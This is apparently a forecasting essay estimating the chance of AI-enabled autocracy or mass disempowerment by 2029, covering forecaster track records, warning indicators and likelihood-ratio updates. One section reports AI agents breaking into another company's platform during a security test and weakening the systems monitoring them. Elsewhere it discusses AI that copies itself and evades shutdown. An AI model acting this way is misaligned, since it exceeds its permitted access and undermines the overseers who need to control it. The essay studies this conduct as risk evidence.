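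Most of the alarming events in *AI 2027* happen in 2027 and later. Its forecasts for the period before then mainly extend trends that already existed when Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it. Getting them roughly right shows skill at reading trends, but doesn't test the predictions about whether AI research will accelerate sharply or what the people in charge will do if it does.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is the first test of the acceleration the scenario predicted, and it puts reality five months ahead. Lifland and colleagues admit that this surprised them. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their mathematical model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Their 2025 scenario anticipated the acceleration better than the model they built later with more data.

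### Dates that moved out and back in

Some critics noticed that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* kept changing their dates. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave AI a 50% chance of matching top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The dates from their April 2026 forecasts are approximate.

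| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecast dates later during 2025. Lifland's reasons included corrections to their model and a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI. Newspapers that reported a retreat from 2027 were comparing the year the group had thought most likely with a later median. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than three years.

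In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast dates moved earlier again. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete reliably, based on how long they take humans. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo now estimated that this length was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the task length he thought would mark full automation of coding from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays at four months, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

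By November, Lifland and colleagues gave individual estimates of 35% to 65% for the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Ten months earlier, Lifland had thought such AI would probably take until 2035.

Good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and Kokotajlo's 2021 date has held up far better than most people's. But the swings in the group's forecasts are large compared with the three years that matter here. Anyone who took the group's median date as given would have judged AI autocracy before 2030 far less plausible in January than in November, even if their views about politics had not changed. A forecast for 2029 should therefore average over a wide range of dates, including some later than the group's current ones.

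### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected AI to automate AI research after that. He also predicted that the United States government would take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028, because AI would be too important to leave to start-ups.

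A scorecard published two years later rated three of his eight main predictions on track. AI had overtaken college graduates at much office work, computing power and algorithms were improving at about the rate he expected, and investment was growing even faster. Four predictions were still open or too early to judge, including human-level AI and the government project.

The one clear failure was the forecast of who would have the technology. Aschenbrenner thought that freely available models would fall behind as leading companies kept their methods secret, giving the United States a lasting advantage. Instead, Chinese developers released models only months behind the best American ones, at a fraction of the price. In his defense, the very best models are still private. But his case for treating model weights as state secrets assumed that secrecy would keep rivals well behind, and so far it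 hasn't.

All such scorecards favour numerical predictions. Test scores and investment are easy to grade, but a claim about who will hold power in 2030 can't be graded until then. A forecaster can therefore build an excellent record on the parts of an argument that are easy to grade before anyone can check the part people care about most.

### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Many experts feared that AI-made fakes would mislead voters on a large scale in 2024, when more countries than ever held national elections. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, based on a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years.

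The technology worked as they expected. That same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Biden still won the primary, even though his supporters had to write in his name.

Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of any national election in 2024. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half weren't meant to deceive. Campaigns used some of these to translate speeches. They argued that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced equally misleading content without AI at little cost.

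The fakes may still have shifted a few thousand votes, which would be very hard to detect. Few of the people who raised the alarm gave a probability or said what would prove them wrong, so most of their forecasts can't be scored properly. But the large, visible effect that many of them described didn't occur. They correctly predicted that convincing fakes would become cheap, but wrongly assumed that a shortage of them had protected elections. Voters mostly believe claims that suit them and distrust the rest, however convincing the recording is.

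Kokotajlo made a similar mistake in his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario is well known for foreseeing how chatbots would develop, but it also described AI propaganda reshaping public debate. He has since accepted that such propaganda hasn't been as effective as he feared.

### Amodei's forecast about office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. That period runs until May 2030, so the forecast can't yet be proved wrong. It is also hard to score because Amodei said this "could" happen without saying how likely he thought it was.

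Early evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs AI hardly affects.

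Amodei may have been right about who would be hurt first, but the effect so far is much smaller than he predicted. Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, it applies only to the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations, which is far short of half of all entry-level office jobs. Todd points out that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. However, the same forecasters had badly underestimated the technology itself.

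Employers have been slow to replace staff, which is good evidence against mass disempowerment by 2029, since that would require job losses far larger than any Amodei described. It is weaker evidence about later years, because firms can keep staff while they learn to use a new tool and then lay many of them off in the next recession.

### Does being right about AI mean being right about power?

Even if *AI 2027* predicted the technology better than other forecasts did, that would not show that it is right about who will end up in charge. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI can do a government's office work by 2028, and a 10% chance that somebody uses it to seize power if it can. Another gives 10% and 1%. Their overall forecasts of a seizure of power are 6% and 0.1%. If the AI then arrives, those forecasts become 10% and 1%. The second forecaster was badly wrong about the technology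 and should now consider a seizure of power ten times as likely as before. But the two still differ tenfold on that risk, and the arrival of the AI doesn't show which of them is right.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Quadrupling their original 0.38% gives about 1.5%, which is still only half the experts' 3%, even though the experts' figure didn't assume that such AI would arrive. On this rough comparison, expecting slow progress explains a good deal of the superforecasters' calm about AI, but they also had more faith that people would cope with it. Carlsmith's estimates differed in the same way from those of another group of superforecasters.

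Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress, including on a mathematics test, but that is not a good reason to ignore their political forecasts. They earned their title mostly on questions about elections, wars and governments, and that record is the relevant one for political questions. Their political estimates do need correcting wherever they assumed weaker AI than now exists, as they probably did in 2022.

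Predictions that depend on a few organisations acting quickly have done better than those that depend on many people or organisations changing what they do. AI companies have earned more than almost anyone expected, and the Pentagon signed contracts with them earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The deepfake forecast, by contrast, required millions of voters to change their minds, and Amodei's requires thousands of employers to reorganise. An AI autocracy would depend mainly on a few actors, so the failure of the deepfake forecast does not show that all fears about AI and politics are exaggerated.

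A forecaster's record on AI is therefore a good reason to trust their dates for AI capabilities, but a poor reason to trust their estimates of how a president or general will use AI. Nobody yet has much of a record on predicting how leaders will use it. The tournament's next batch of questions, including one on the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, comes due in 2030, just after the deadline.

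## Present-day events as warning signs

Many people look to the news for signs of a coming AI autocracy. In 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems, the founders of a leading AI company arranged to keep control of it, and California sued OpenAI. Most of these events should change a forecast only slightly, because they could easily have happened even if no autocracy were coming.

### Choosing an indicator in advance

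An indicator is an event that a forecaster decides in advance to treat as evidence. Choosing it in advance matters because the news nearly always contains some events that suggest approaching dictatorship and others that suggest healthy democracy. A good indicator is much more likely to occur if the feared outcome is coming than if it isn't, and it appears early enough for people to act.

A strong indicator of AI autocracy will usually not appear, and its absence is only slightly reassuring. Suppose a forecaster gives AI autocracy a 1% chance and watches for a government that puts armed autonomous units under its leader's personal command and refuses to let the legislature inspect them. If that has a 20% chance of happening when an AI autocracy is on the way and a 0.5% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 40, and the event would raise the forecast from 1% to about 29%. If it doesn't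 happen, which is more than 99% likely, the forecast falls only to 0.8%.

The Forecasting Research Institute measures an indicator's "value of information", which depends on how much the indicator would change someone's mind and how likely it is to happen. Timing matters separately, because an indicator that appears a month before a coup is almost useless for a forecast with a 2029 deadline.

An impressive new AI capability can be a poor warning sign. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends asking whether the capability changes an existing balance, such as the one between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. A model that is twice as good at hacking helps someone plotting to seize power much less if everyone else can use it to fix their systems first.

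### What would change people's minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for events before the end of 2030 that would bring the views of two opposed groups closer together. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people seriously concerned about AI. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. Almost no dictatorship would count as either outcome, so the results are more useful for showing how people weigh evidence than for estimating the risk of autocracy.

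The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two groups still disagreed, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Scholars who try this kind of collaboration in other fields often struggle to say whether it changed their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated.

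The indicator that most narrowed the gap between sceptics and concerned participants was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

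Even this indicator would do little to narrow the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant. The median pair were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the researchers expected METR's finding to shrink that gap by about 5%. The gap would narrow if METR found nothing, because the concerned person would become less worried. If METR did find these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned person would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly more.

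The two groups mostly found different events informative. Sceptics wanted to see concrete harm or the means to cause it, such as a technology that could kill everyone or an AI that swung an election on its own initiative. The concerned group cared more about war between major powers and progress in controlling AI. The most informative indicator for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Several popular indicators, including faster American economic growth and a legal requirement to test AI before release, had no informational value for the median member of either group.

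People can also disagree about whether an event is good or bad news. One question described two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would put the risk of catastrophe at 37%. On a similar question that allowed about an hour of thought, the answer was 17%, lower than the forecast if no such incidents happened. Deaths would show that AI was dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting.

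Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Such displacement is closer to mass disempowerment than extinction is, and both medians fall well after 2029.

### A test for administrative disempowerment

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for better indicators by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each for events that would make human extinction from AI by 2100 more or less likely, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. Among those that would resolve by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites.

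Experts and superforecasters both gave the highest rating for 2030 to a question on "administrative disempowerment". Manifold, which hosts a version of it, lists five ways for the answer to be yes before 2030:

- AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's people from a significant part of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long.
- They prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.
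- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months.
- They restrict lawful internet access for more than 10% of a population for three months.
- They legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

On average, the experts gave this a 37% chance and the superforecasters 16%. If it happened, the experts' estimates of extinction risk would rise by a factor of 1.9 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 13. But the larger figure comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who would go from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven would not change their estimates on average. Only five experts answered the question, so their figure is uncertain too.

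A reader asked why a warning of this kind would make the experts more afraid when it might prompt governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the sample was very small, and that experts might expect a weak response to this sort of harm or think such harm is especially hard to recover from.

The question is less useful for predicting AI autocracy, because the answer can be yes when nobody has seized power. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible financial crime. If AI had made those decisions, the freezes had lasted a year and each account had belonged to a different person, Britain would have passed the 1% threshold. The answer can also be no despite severe repression. Uyghurs make up less than 1% of China's population, so a system that controlled every Uyghur's movements, money and job would meet none of the conditions. A better question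 would ask whether officials had used AI against lawful opponents of the government, and what share of the targeted group was affected.

### AI agents that exceed their authority

The clearest warnings of 2026 concerned human control of AI. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In July, agents in a security test broke into another company's platform. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. In other cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them.

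These incidents are evidence for the danger of an AI takeover, because agents acted without permission and human supervision didn't always stop them. They come close to parts of the METR indicator, although breaking into one company is much easier than surviving for months while people try to shut the system down.

The implications of these incidents for AI autocracy are less clear. Unreliable AI is an obstacle to a human plotter, because a president who wants to replace disobedient officials with AI gains little if the AI also disobeys. But a company that can't tell why its agents broke the rules would probably also struggle to detect a secret loyalty. The incidents therefore suggest that a plot would be somewhat easier to hide but somewhat less certain to succeed.

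The number of cases is a poor measure of whether AI behavior is getting worse. OpenAI published them itself, and a company that published nothing would appear safer. If new laws force every developer to report such incidents in 2027, the count will rise even if AI behaves better.

### Who controls the companies

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026) explains that public shareholders will have almost no control. A trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a holding company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote through a single share. The founders can give away most of their wealth without losing that vote, and their control ends only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

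A founder's control of most shareholder votes is weak evidence that a takeover led by a company's chief executive is coming. It deserves attention because such a takeover would be easier if few people could overrule the chief executive. But founders of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, kept majority votes long before AI could do their engineers' work. Founders who wanted to protect a safety mission from impatient investors would also choose a similar arrangement. If founders had a 70% chance of arranging such control in a world heading for AI autocracy and a 60% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2.

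The trust and the founders can also check each other to some extent. It would be more alarming if one founder gained the power to overrule the trust and the other founders, or if the company stopped outside evaluators from examining its strongest models.

### AI in surveillance and repression

Governments already use AI to watch and punish people. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They followed each from conception to its current state, using procurement notices, audits, investigative reports and other public sources, most of which they examined in mid-2025.

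China's surveillance system in Xinjiang combines biometric, medical, location and communications data on Uyghurs. It uses advanced image recognition to collect information but fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain. Moscow officials introduced facial recognition on the metro as a convenient way to pay. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Former protesters also reported arrests shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

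Sania and colleagues found that many of the same features enable such abuse in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected sharp differences. Police who search an American network of licence-plate cameras must record a reason, but the reasons are often so vague that nobody can audit the searches. Informal sharing between private camera owners and the police gives federal agencies a way around state privacy laws. In Britain, police have wide discretion over when to use facial-recognition vans.

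They conclude that AI-enabled authoritarianism is a present danger that doesn't depend on highly capable models. This is convincing, and it matters most for backsliding helped by AI. But the same finding makes the existence of these systems a weak indicator of which way a country is heading, if stable democracies and dictatorships both buy them. Their use against peaceful opponents, as in Moscow, would be a much stronger one.

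The six cases can't show how common such abuse is, because Sania and colleagues chose systems that were varied and had documents available. They also looked for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later work. The cases also don't show that any ruler needed AI, since Russia and China were autocracies before these systems existed, and police in both countries had long detained protesters without facial recognition.

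### How much work soldiers and officials have handed over

The Israeli military's Lavender system shows how far automation can go while people formally remain in charge. Lavender identified suspected militants in Gaza as possible targets, with an error rate of about 10%. The military says that analysts checked each target against legal criteria. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was male.

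If those reports are accurate, the software made most of the judgements, while people still approved and carried out the attacks. An analyst with 20 seconds to decide is a poor safeguard against killing the wrong person, but both the analyst and the pilot would notice an order to attack parliament. A plotter needs to remove those people from the process, and the bottlenecks Steckler described still make that slow.

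Civil services have handed over even less to AI. Amsterdam developed an AI system to flag welfare applications for possible fraud, found in testing that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens more often, and scrapped it after a series of audits. Many American officials use AI every week, but as a tool in their own jobs. The US federal workforce shrank by roughly 300,000 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that AI is replacing officials. Most of those people left through resignation and early-retirement schemes, under a government that wanted fewer employees whether or not AI could do their work.

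Government headcounts are a misleading indicator. It would be better to track which decisions a ministry's AI can carry out without an official's signature, and who can change the AI's instructions. If one person in the leader's office can rewrite the instructions of a tax authority's AI, the authority has lost a check on the leader even if it still employs thousands of people.

### Signs of resistance

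Governments can restrict AI products quickly when they have legal grounds. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over concerns about personal data, within days of its becoming popular. But blocking a public release doesn't prevent a developer from using its model internally. It could even widen the gap in access between a few insiders and everyone else, which Forethought fears. A rule that covered internal use, or gave outside inspectors access to unreleased models, would be more reassuring.

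California's lawsuit goes further because it concerns a model being tested rather than one on sale. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, arguing that July's break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The suit shows that a large state is willing to take a powerful AI company to court, but it is not yet clear that the state can win, or that a court could act within weeks if AI research accelerated sharply. The suit also offers no protection against a plot by the government itself.

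The midterm elections tested whether AI companies could turn money into political power. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups favouring safety rules did well. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. That is some evidence against gradual disempowerment in the near term, since candidates still took up voters' worries despite the industry's spending. But Transformer judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and some of the industry's candidates may have lost because it was a bad year for Republicans. Transformer expects strong AI laws to become much more likely, though they would still need President Trump's signature.

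### Updating on two events

A likelihood ratio expresses these impressions as numbers. Suppose a forecaster gave AI autocracy by the end of 2029 a 1% chance in June 2026, then learned about July's break-in and the poor results of the industry's campaign groups. The percentages in the middle columns are invented.

| Event | Chance if AI autocracy is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Forecast afterwards |
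|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into another company | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Industry campaign groups do poorly | 35% | 50% | 0.7 | 1.05% |

The break-in gets a ratio above 1 because an AI autocracy by 2029 would probably require very rapid progress, which makes such incidents more likely. The ratio isn't higher because many worlds with capable, badly supervised agents never become dictatorships. The election result gets a ratio below 1 because companies on the way to political dominance should be less likely to lose. The ratio isn't much lower because many of these companies would still lose an election first.

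In odds, the calculation is 1/99 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05/99, which is a probability of just over 1%. The two events were widely reported, but together they barely change the forecast. Someone who thought the break-in was three times as likely in a world heading for AI autocracy as in one that isn't would get about 2.1%. The choice of ratio therefore matters, but no plausible choice would raise the forecast from 1% to 30%.

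Forecasters who update on the same evidence will still disagree if they started far apart. With the same two ratios, a sceptic who started at 0.1% would stay at about 0.1%, and a worried forecaster who started at 10% would move to 10.4%.

### Events that both sides expected

An event is informative only if people with competing views gave it different probabilities. For the forecasts from the 2023 collaboration, the last column divides the concerned group's median by the sceptics', so a figure above 1 means the event would support the concerned group's view.

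| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can spread, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 |
| The US government requires testing before AI is deployed | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| AI reaches a set level of coding ability | 65% | 70% | 0.9 |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |

Both groups expected the coding milestone, so neither should count it as evidence against the other. Someone who becomes more frightened each time AI writes better software has probably counted the same expectation twice, once in the original forecast and again when it came true.

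A surprising event isn't necessarily informative. Both groups thought the mathematical advance was unlikely, and AI has since solved famous open problems. If anything, this favours the sceptics, who gave the advance twice the probability that the other group did. Both groups should rethink how fast AI is improving, but the sceptics had said beforehand that the advance would barely change their estimate of catastrophe.

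The testing requirement shows another mistake forecasters can make, which is to judge a warning sign by who predicted it. If the requirement became law, the concerned group would have proved much better at predicting regulation. Yet the median member of each group said it wouldn't change their estimate of the danger at all. A forecaster has to ask instead how likely the event would be if an AI autocracy were coming.

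### Related events are not separate evidence

California's lawsuit happened because of July's break-in. Once a forecaster has counted the break-in, the lawsuit adds only what it shows about the state's response, which is mildly reassuring. Treating the break-in, the disclosures that followed and the lawsuit as three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would overstate the evidence by multiplying the odds by about 3.4.

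The same correction applies to the elections. The industry's campaign groups did poorly the same night Democrats won both houses of Congress, and one national swing may explain much of both results. Someone who had already lowered their forecast because of the Democratic victory might give the campaign groups' failure a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.7. In the example above, the forecast would then end at about 1.35%.

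The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the 2023 collaboration hadn't asked participants how the indicators were connected. It pointed out that AI is more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI in a world where METR finds power-seeking AI.

McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters how every combination of four indicators would change their estimates of extinction risk. On its own, administrative disempowerment would multiply the group's average estimate by 13.4, cheap pathogens that could cause extinction by 1.9, AI that kills over a million people without an effective response by 23.2, and an AI that developers shut down for seeking power by 2.4. If the indicators were independent, all four together would multiply the estimate by more than 1,400, turning a starting risk of 0.25% into an impossible 350%. When the superforecasters considered all four happening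 together, their estimate rose about elevenfold. The comparison is rough, because a few extreme answers inflate the separate figures and the group's starting estimate had risen to 0.94% by the second survey. Even so, the indicators overlap so much that once three had happened, the fourth would give the superforecasters much less new evidence than it would alone.

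## Putting the evidence together and setting a level of confidence

Bodies of evidence can overlap just as single events can. Most of the available estimates imply that AI autocracy by the end of 2029 is unlikely. The estimates from Davidson, nonplus and the AI Futures Project come to between about 0.2% and 2.3% over three years, and Treisman's hazard for the United States is at the bottom of that range. The estimates and LEAP's conditional forecasts also imply that faster AI progress would raise the risk.

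This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasts aren't independent. If five forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, all five forecasts together are only as informative as about 1.2 independent ones (5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2). The people who study AI-enabled coups read one another's drafts, and nearly everyone bases their AI timelines on the same few trends in test scores. Sceptics share assumptions too. Treisman's model and the base rates that superforecasters start from both rely on a past in which rulers needed soldiers and officials. The estimates also cluster around 1% partly because every long-range one needed a similar guess about how much of the risk falls before 2030.

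### Where history and causal argument conflict

Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, found past cases reassuring about the United States, though he warned in Good Authority that "the pattern could change". Forethought argues that AI could remove what protected the country. More data on past cases can't settle this. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe today's AI rather than the AI people fear.

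Scholars also disagree about what the history shows. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older theories of democratic stability would have highlighted the risk of backsliding in the United States, which was hard to explain with many recent theories.

A forecaster can use both kinds of evidence by considering two cases. If AI can't yet replace the people a ruler depends on, the historical rate still applies. If it can, the forecaster has to judge how likely somebody is to exploit that before the forecast period ends. The weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on how soon AI becomes able to replace those people.

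### A range for AI autocracy

Treisman's hazard of democratic breakdown for a country like the United States comes to 0.21% over three years. If eight large democracies all had that risk, the chance of at least one breakdown would be 1 − 0.9979^8, or about 1.7%. But the autocracy question also covers about three poorer democracies, which raise that chance to about 25%. Few such breakdowns would count, because AI must also have been indispensable and the new rulers must have defied a court or legislature.

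AI could also enable a seizure of power that would otherwise fail. The probability of this is the chance that AI is capable enough by the end of 2028, multiplied by the chance that, if it is, somebody uses it to seize power in a large democracy before the deadline.

Forecasts of AI capability differ widely. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. By November, Lifland and colleagues gave estimates of 35% to 65% for the chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The LEAP panel looks too cautious. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Setting the chance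 of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 30% gives some weight to both groups.

There is much less evidence about whether a seizure would succeed. Nonplus's 23% can serve as a starting point. The earlier adjustments for obedient AI, the first year and existing autocracies reduce it to about 1.2%. A plotter might also succeed with AI short of superintelligence, so the table raises the figure to 2%. All the table's inputs are illustrative.

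| Input | Low | Middle | High | Total if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large democracy breaks down by ordinary means | 15% | 25% | 35% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| AI was indispensable to that breakdown, and it meets the other conditions | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| AI is capable enough by the end of 2028 | 5% | 30% | 60% | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| If so, somebody uses it to seize a large democracy by the end of 2029 | 0.2% | 2% | 8% | 0.6% to 2.9% |

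With the middle values, ordinary breakdowns contribute 25% × 2%, or 0.5%, and seizures that AI makes possible contribute 30% × 2%, or 0.6%. The total is about 1.1%. Setting every input low gives about 0.1%, and setting every input high gives about 6.5%.

The chance of a successful seizure affects the result most, because its plausible values differ by a factor of 40. Forecasters are also less likely to learn about it before 2029 than about any other input, and news about capability will come sooner. Someone who became certain that AI would be capable enough by the end of 2028 should raise the total to about 2.5%, and someone certain that it wouldn't be should lower it to 0.5%. To avoid the multiple-stage fallacy, the 2% chance of a successful seizure must be estimated for a world in which AI has advanced that fast and governments are as unprepared as they would be then.

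One input beyond its range could push the total above 10%. A 14% chance of a successful seizure would be enough if the other three inputs were high, as would a 32% chance if they had their middle values. Anyone who accepts the table's ranges can be fairly confident that the risk is below 10%, but has much less reason to be confident that it is 1% rather than 3%.

### What is missing for mass disempowerment

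The same method works badly for the disempowerment question, because nobody has good estimates of most of the inputs.

| What a forecaster needs to know | Nearest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could do most paid work | Forecasts for AGI and white-collar work | A comparable forecast for manual work |
| How fast employers would then replace people | Small early effects on young workers | Any case of a technology halving employment within a few years |
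| Whether people would lose political influence too | Countries that live on oil | A measure of influence that doesn't depend on elections or a panel's opinion |
| The chance of an AI takeover that leaves survivors | LEAP's 1% for a catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid | An estimate that separates losing control from mass death |

We can at least compare the speed of replacement with a known shock. In April 2020, when lockdowns closed much of the American economy, employment among people aged 25 to 54 fell from about 80% to about 70%. A yes on the disempowerment question would require a fall roughly three times as large, caused mainly by AI.

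Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI could do most office work by the end of 2028. If it can, suppose there is a 1% chance that employment in some rich democracy falls below half by the deadline, and if that happens, a 20% chance that people there also lose their political influence. Multiplying these gives 0.06%. For a takeover, the 30% chance stays the same, but suppose there is then a 2% chance that AI seizes power in time and an even chance that people survive. That gives 0.3%. Adding the two results gives just under 0.4%.

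Other defensible inputs give results from less than 0.01% to about 4.5%. Most of that range comes from the takeover estimate, since Christiano's warning would justify a far higher number and the superforecasters' record would justify a far lower one. The 0.4% estimate illustrates how the parts fit together, but it deserves much less confidence than the 1.1% estimate for autocracy.

### Why small probabilities are hard to check

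Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to every event in a long series and another gives 5%. Each event that doesn't happen multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Each event that does happen multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 0.05/0.01, or 5, which cancels the evidence from 39 events that didn't happen.

Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios. If the true rate is 1%, the average question moves the logarithm of the odds towards the first forecaster by

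0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) = 0.0247.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, which is about 3.00, so it takes about 121 questions. If the true rate is 5%, the average movement towards the second forecaster is

0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.0413,

and about 73 questions are enough. These are averages for someone who starts with even odds, and an unlucky run could take much longer.

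A forecaster who faced a question like the autocracy one every three years would need more than 350 years to answer 121. Asking about ten countries at once wouldn't shorten this to 35 years, because a breakthrough in AI could threaten all ten together. Researchers could test people on other rare events, such as coups in poor countries or bank failures, but someone who forecasts those well might still misjudge AI.

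### How to ask about small probabilities

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a study of errors in probability judgement, notes that participants tend to answer in multiples of 5 or 10 percentage points. Someone who rounds this way and thinks an event has a 1% chance will say 0% or 5%, and both answers are badly wrong. Even experienced forecasters sometimes round to zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found that on four questions in the 2022 tournament, 3% to 6% of answers were exactly zero, and at least two thirds of those came from superforecasters.

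Asking about a risk can also distort the answer. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute explains that people normally treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. A survey devoted to AI autocracy might therefore get higher probability estimates simply because it made people picture one.

In 2023 the institute compared answers given as percentages with answers given as "1 in X". The "1 in X" version also showed ten examples of known odds, from a coin toss to a newborn's 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president, so either the format or the examples could have lowered the answers. To find out which did, researchers would have to show some people the examples as percentages and give others the "1 in X" format with examples of more ordinary odds.

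Comparing the forecast with familiar risks is still useful if the examples lie on both sides of the plausible answer. The chance of getting two sixes with two dice is 2.8%, three sixes with three dice 0.5%, and ten heads in a row 0.1%. A forecaster who would rather bet on an AI autocracy by 2029 than on three sixes, for the same prize, must think the autocracy has more than a 0.5% chance. Most people find it easier to choose between two bets than to come up with a probability directly.

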